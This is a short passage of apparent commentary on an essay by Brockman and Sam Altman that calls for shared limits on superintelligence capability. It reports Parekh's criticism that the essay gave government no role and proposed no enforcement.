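A person can support a slowdown while funding opponents of AI regulation. In a November 30 essay, Brockman and Sam Altman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they gave the government no role and proposed no means of enforcement.
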